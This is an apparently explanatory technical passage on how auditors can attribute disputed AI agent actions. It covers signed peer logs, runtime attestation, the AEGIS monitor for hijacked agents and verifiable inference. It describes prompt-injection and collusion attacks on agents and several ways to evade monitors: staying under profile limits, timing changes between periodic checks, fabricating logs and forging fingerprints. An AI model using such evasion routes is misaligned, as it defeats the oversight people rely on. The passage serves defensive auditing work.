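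Suppose the machines sign every message and every receipt. A dispute over a message *m* from host B to host A could then turn out as follows:

| Host A's log | Host B's log | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Received *m*, with B's signature | Sent *m* | Both sides agree that B sent *m* |
| Received *m*, with B's signature | No such message | B's log is incomplete, or someone else has B's key |
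| Received *m*, without a signature | No such message | One log is wrong, but the logs don't show which |
| No such message | Sent *m*, with A's signed receipt | A's log is incomplete, or someone else has A's key |

*The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection* describes how signed evidence can settle cases in which two machines accuse each other.

PeerReview guarantees that if a correctly working machine observes the effects of a fault, the system eventually detects the fault and links it to a faulty machine. It also guarantees that a correctly working machine can always defend itself against a false accusation. In the invoice example, the bank's record shows that no payment left the account, but host B signed a reply saying that one did. Together, the record and the reply expose host B and support host A's version of what it received.

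The guarantees don't cover a fabricated exchange between two dishonest machines. Suppose one operator controls hosts A and B. The operator adds a fake message from the employee's chat service on host B to both logs, and both machines sign it. The hash chains are valid and the logs agree, so an auditor can't detect the fabrication from these logs alone, as with Zhao's omitted action. No honest machine has observed any effect of the fake message either.

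When the researchers presented *PeerReview* in 2007, someone asked how they prevented collusion. They said they used a calculation called consistent hashing to assign witnesses to each machine, which makes it harder for a machine to pick friendly ones. But even an honest witness would find nothing wrong with two logs that record the same invented message.

An auditor should therefore consider who runs each machine rather than how many machines signed. If the firm is a suspect, a matching record from another of its servers adds little. A matching record from the bank, or from the press office that received tx-23, is much stronger evidence because those organisations have no obvious reason to help the firm.

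PeerReview also saves work by checking only a random sample of the logs. If an auditor checks each section with a probability of 10%, a single false entry has a 90% chance of going undetected, while misconduct spread over 20 sections has only about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Sampling is good at finding repeated misconduct, but an auditor investigating one email should check that part of the log directly.

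### Checking a machine while it runs

Spina and colleagues try to make attestation cover run time as well as load time by collecting new evidence throughout a machine's life. They divide this evidence into three layers, the last of which has two parts.

| Layer | What the software checks |
|---|---|
| Platform | The TEE's hardware report, firmware versions and boot measurements |
| Image | Hashes and signatures of the kernel, containers and configuration files |
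| Runtime: kernel | Hashes of two tables that direct requests and interrupts, and a list of loaded kernel modules |
| Runtime: programs | New executables, started processes, outgoing connections and the pattern of system calls |

A *system call* is a program's request to the kernel, for example to open a file or connect to a server. The framework's suggested default is to check the runtime layer every 60 seconds. An *appraiser*, which runs inside the TEE or beside it, compares the evidence with approved values and issues a verdict of pass, alert or fail.

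When a machine fails a check, its owner withdraws trust from it and replaces it. The owner can also withhold encryption keys, as with Keylime, so that the failed machine soon can no longer do its work. Host A also fails if it sends no results for twice the checking interval (two minutes by default). After either kind of failure, the entries logged since the last passed check are in doubt for an auditor.

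The platform's vendor sets the approved values for the kernel and monitoring programs, and the customer can't override them. This is particularly useful against a dishonest operator, but the operator still sets the rules for the application's behaviour at run time. If the operator is the suspect, the auditor has to check whether those rules would have allowed the misconduct.

The appraiser keeps the raw evidence inside the protected environment and publishes only a signed verdict. This protects confidential data and saves bandwidth, but an outside auditor can't repeat the check later. A faulty appraiser could sign a false pass, so Spina and colleagues recommend measuring its policy as well. Where disputes are likely, keeping an encrypted copy of the raw evidence for an independent auditor would also make sense.

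The runtime checks in the table could easily miss an altered logger because none of them hashes the memory of an ordinary program. If an attacker changes the recipient's address in the logger's memory just before it writes the entry for tx-23, the logger starts no new process, opens no unusual connection and makes the same system calls as before. Spina and colleagues exclude such attacks, which change a program's data without changing its flow of execution.

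The paper also acknowledges that an attacker with enough privileges can redirect kernel functions without altering the two tables or the list of modules. To detect this, the monitoring software has to list the active hooks (places where someone has diverted a function) and compare them with the expected ones. The framework recommends this check but doesn't require it.

Periodic checks can also miss brief changes. If an attacker changes one of the kernel tables for ten seconds at a time unrelated to the schedule and then restores it, checks every 60 seconds have a 10/60, or 17%, chance of catching the change. An attacker who knows the schedule can avoid the checks altogether. The framework also supports checks on demand, which an auditor could run at unpredictable times.

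The framework was a public review draft in May 2026 and leaves the choice of software to others. MITRE and its partners plan an open-source reference implementation for a later stage.

### AEGIS and the behaviour of agents

The research-cluster monitoring by Li and colleagues is part of AEGIS, a system that checks whether an agent's actions fit its task. They are mainly concerned with authorised agents hijacked by hidden instructions.

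Each agent gets a profile that lists the files, network addresses and tools it may use, along with limits on data, running time and contact with other agents. A small program in the Linux kernel watches six system calls for opening, reading and writing files, connecting to and sending data over a network, and starting programs. Every second, another program on the machine signs a bundle containing the agent's file accesses, the amount of data it moved and a hash of its process state, and sends it to a central verifier.

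The verifier compares the bundle with the profile and can slow, suspend or stop the agent's job. It also looks for connections between agents. For example, it raises an alert if one agent writes to a file and another soon reads it, because they could be passing data to each other.

Li and colleagues tested four attacks on one server with 256 processor cores:

- a hidden instruction in shared research data
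- a hidden instruction that another user's job left in a shared temporary folder
- a compromised tool
- two agents working together to send data out

Each attack ran three times, and AEGIS detected all 12 runs in the first bundle after the injection. The median delay was about 500 milliseconds, by which time the agents had sent between 50 and 519 bytes. The delay comes mostly from the test design, because the attacks began halfway through the one-second interval. With a ten-second interval, the delay rose to five seconds.

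The verifier used less than 0.055% of the processor's capacity at the one-second setting. In tests that only made system calls, monitoring those calls added 24% to the time for opening files and 28% to the time for reading them. Li and colleagues regard these increases as upper limits for normal work.

A separate set of tests used recorded traces in a controlled program. Network monitoring, file auditing and a strict sandbox each caught two of the four attacks, while AEGIS caught all four. But AEGIS missed the compromised tool without its optional list of known injection patterns, which is off by default. It raised no false alarms during 42 harmless actions, but the sample is so small that a false alarm rate of up to about 7% would be consistent with the result, even if the actions were independent and typical.

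For attribution, the record of system calls may be more useful than the alarms. If host A's agent log contains no network activity at 10:04 but the kernel recorded a connection to the mail server, the agent's log probably omits that connection. The kernel's record is less helpful if the agent logged the wrong recipient, because the recipient's address is inside an encrypted message.

The tests don't show how AEGIS would perform against someone who had read the agent's profile. Without breaking the basic rules, a hijacked agent could take data from files it is allowed to read and send it to its usual language model provider in amounts below its limit. AEGIS also wouldn't stop a dishonest administrator from altering the kernel, the monitoring program or the job scheduler. Li and colleagues don't describe a TPM or TEE that protects the key for signing the evidence. Measuring the monitoring program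 and keeping its key in hardware would be an obvious improvement, but they haven't tested that combination.

### Repeating the model's calculation

An auditor could also check a log by running the same model again with the same context. If entry 22 records that the approved model requested email tx-23, the auditor could see whether the model makes the same request again. Exact repetition usually fails because of the random choices and rounding differences that Sokolov describes. PeerReview has a similar limitation, since it is designed for machines that always respond to the same inputs in the same way.

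*Verifiable inference* methods try to make the check possible despite these differences. *DiFR* (2025) describes one in which the provider and the verifier use the same random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. Each token (a word or part of a word) is then almost fixed:

token *t* = Choose(model(context, earlier tokens), random number *t* from the seed).

The verifier reruns the model and looks for more differences than rounding would normally cause. From only 300 tokens of output, the method could detect a model whose weights had been compressed to four bits each. Its score for separating honest from altered output was above 0.999, where 1 is perfect. The provider does no extra work, but the verifier needs the weights and enough computing power to run the model.

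Somebody other than the operator should choose the seed before the run. If a convenient response has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing on each run, an operator who can try 3,000 seeds has a 95% chance of finding it. The operator could then present that run as the only one.

A second approach compares *activations*, the intermediate numbers inside the model. In TOPLOC, the provider commits to compact fingerprints of these numbers, which let an auditor detect a different model or prompt despite small rounding differences. However, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) explains that such fingerprints can't show that the model wrote the text. A dishonest provider could write "send the email" itself, run those words through the genuine model and record matching fingerprints. The method is therefore weak evidence in a dispute about fabrication unless the auditor also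 checks the random choices used to select each word.

Zero-knowledge proofs could establish that a model calculated correctly without revealing its weights. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey, reports that one such system, zkLLM, takes under 15 minutes per proof for models with up to 13 billion parameters. At 15 minutes each, proving 100 model calls would take 25 hours. Bicakci considers the computation prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters.

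The same survey describes a statistical test that a customer can run without the provider's help, comparing the service's responses with those from a trusted copy of the model. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a change. But it covers the service as a whole and can't verify the response that led to tx-23. If the model is closed, the customer has no trusted copy, so they can only look for changes over time.

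*FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to provide proofs for closed commercial models that anyone could check on an ordinary processor. A proof would show that the provider has a record of a calculation that fits the published model and produced the response. The proof could still pass if a small share of the calculation and of the tokens broke the rules, up to public limits.

These limits may suit customers who want to know whether they received the model they paid for, but they could be too loose for a dispute over one email. If the limit for tokens were 1%, a 300-token response could contain three tokens that the model's rules wouldn't have produced, and changing a single word can reverse an instruction. *FlashProve-Next* also argues that creating a valid record afterwards would cost at least as much as running the model honestly. This removes the incentive for a provider that wants to save money,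 but a firm that wants to escape blame for tx-23 might still pay for an extra run.

For open models, replaying a few disputed responses with an agreed seed looks like the most practical option today. The logger has to save the full context, the seed, the settings and the exact model version when the agent acts. Someone has to keep the weights, because the provider may have retired the model before a dispute begins. Even a perfect replay wouldn't correct false inputs. Replaying entry 45 would show only that the approved model, given host B's reply, wrote that it had paid the invoice.
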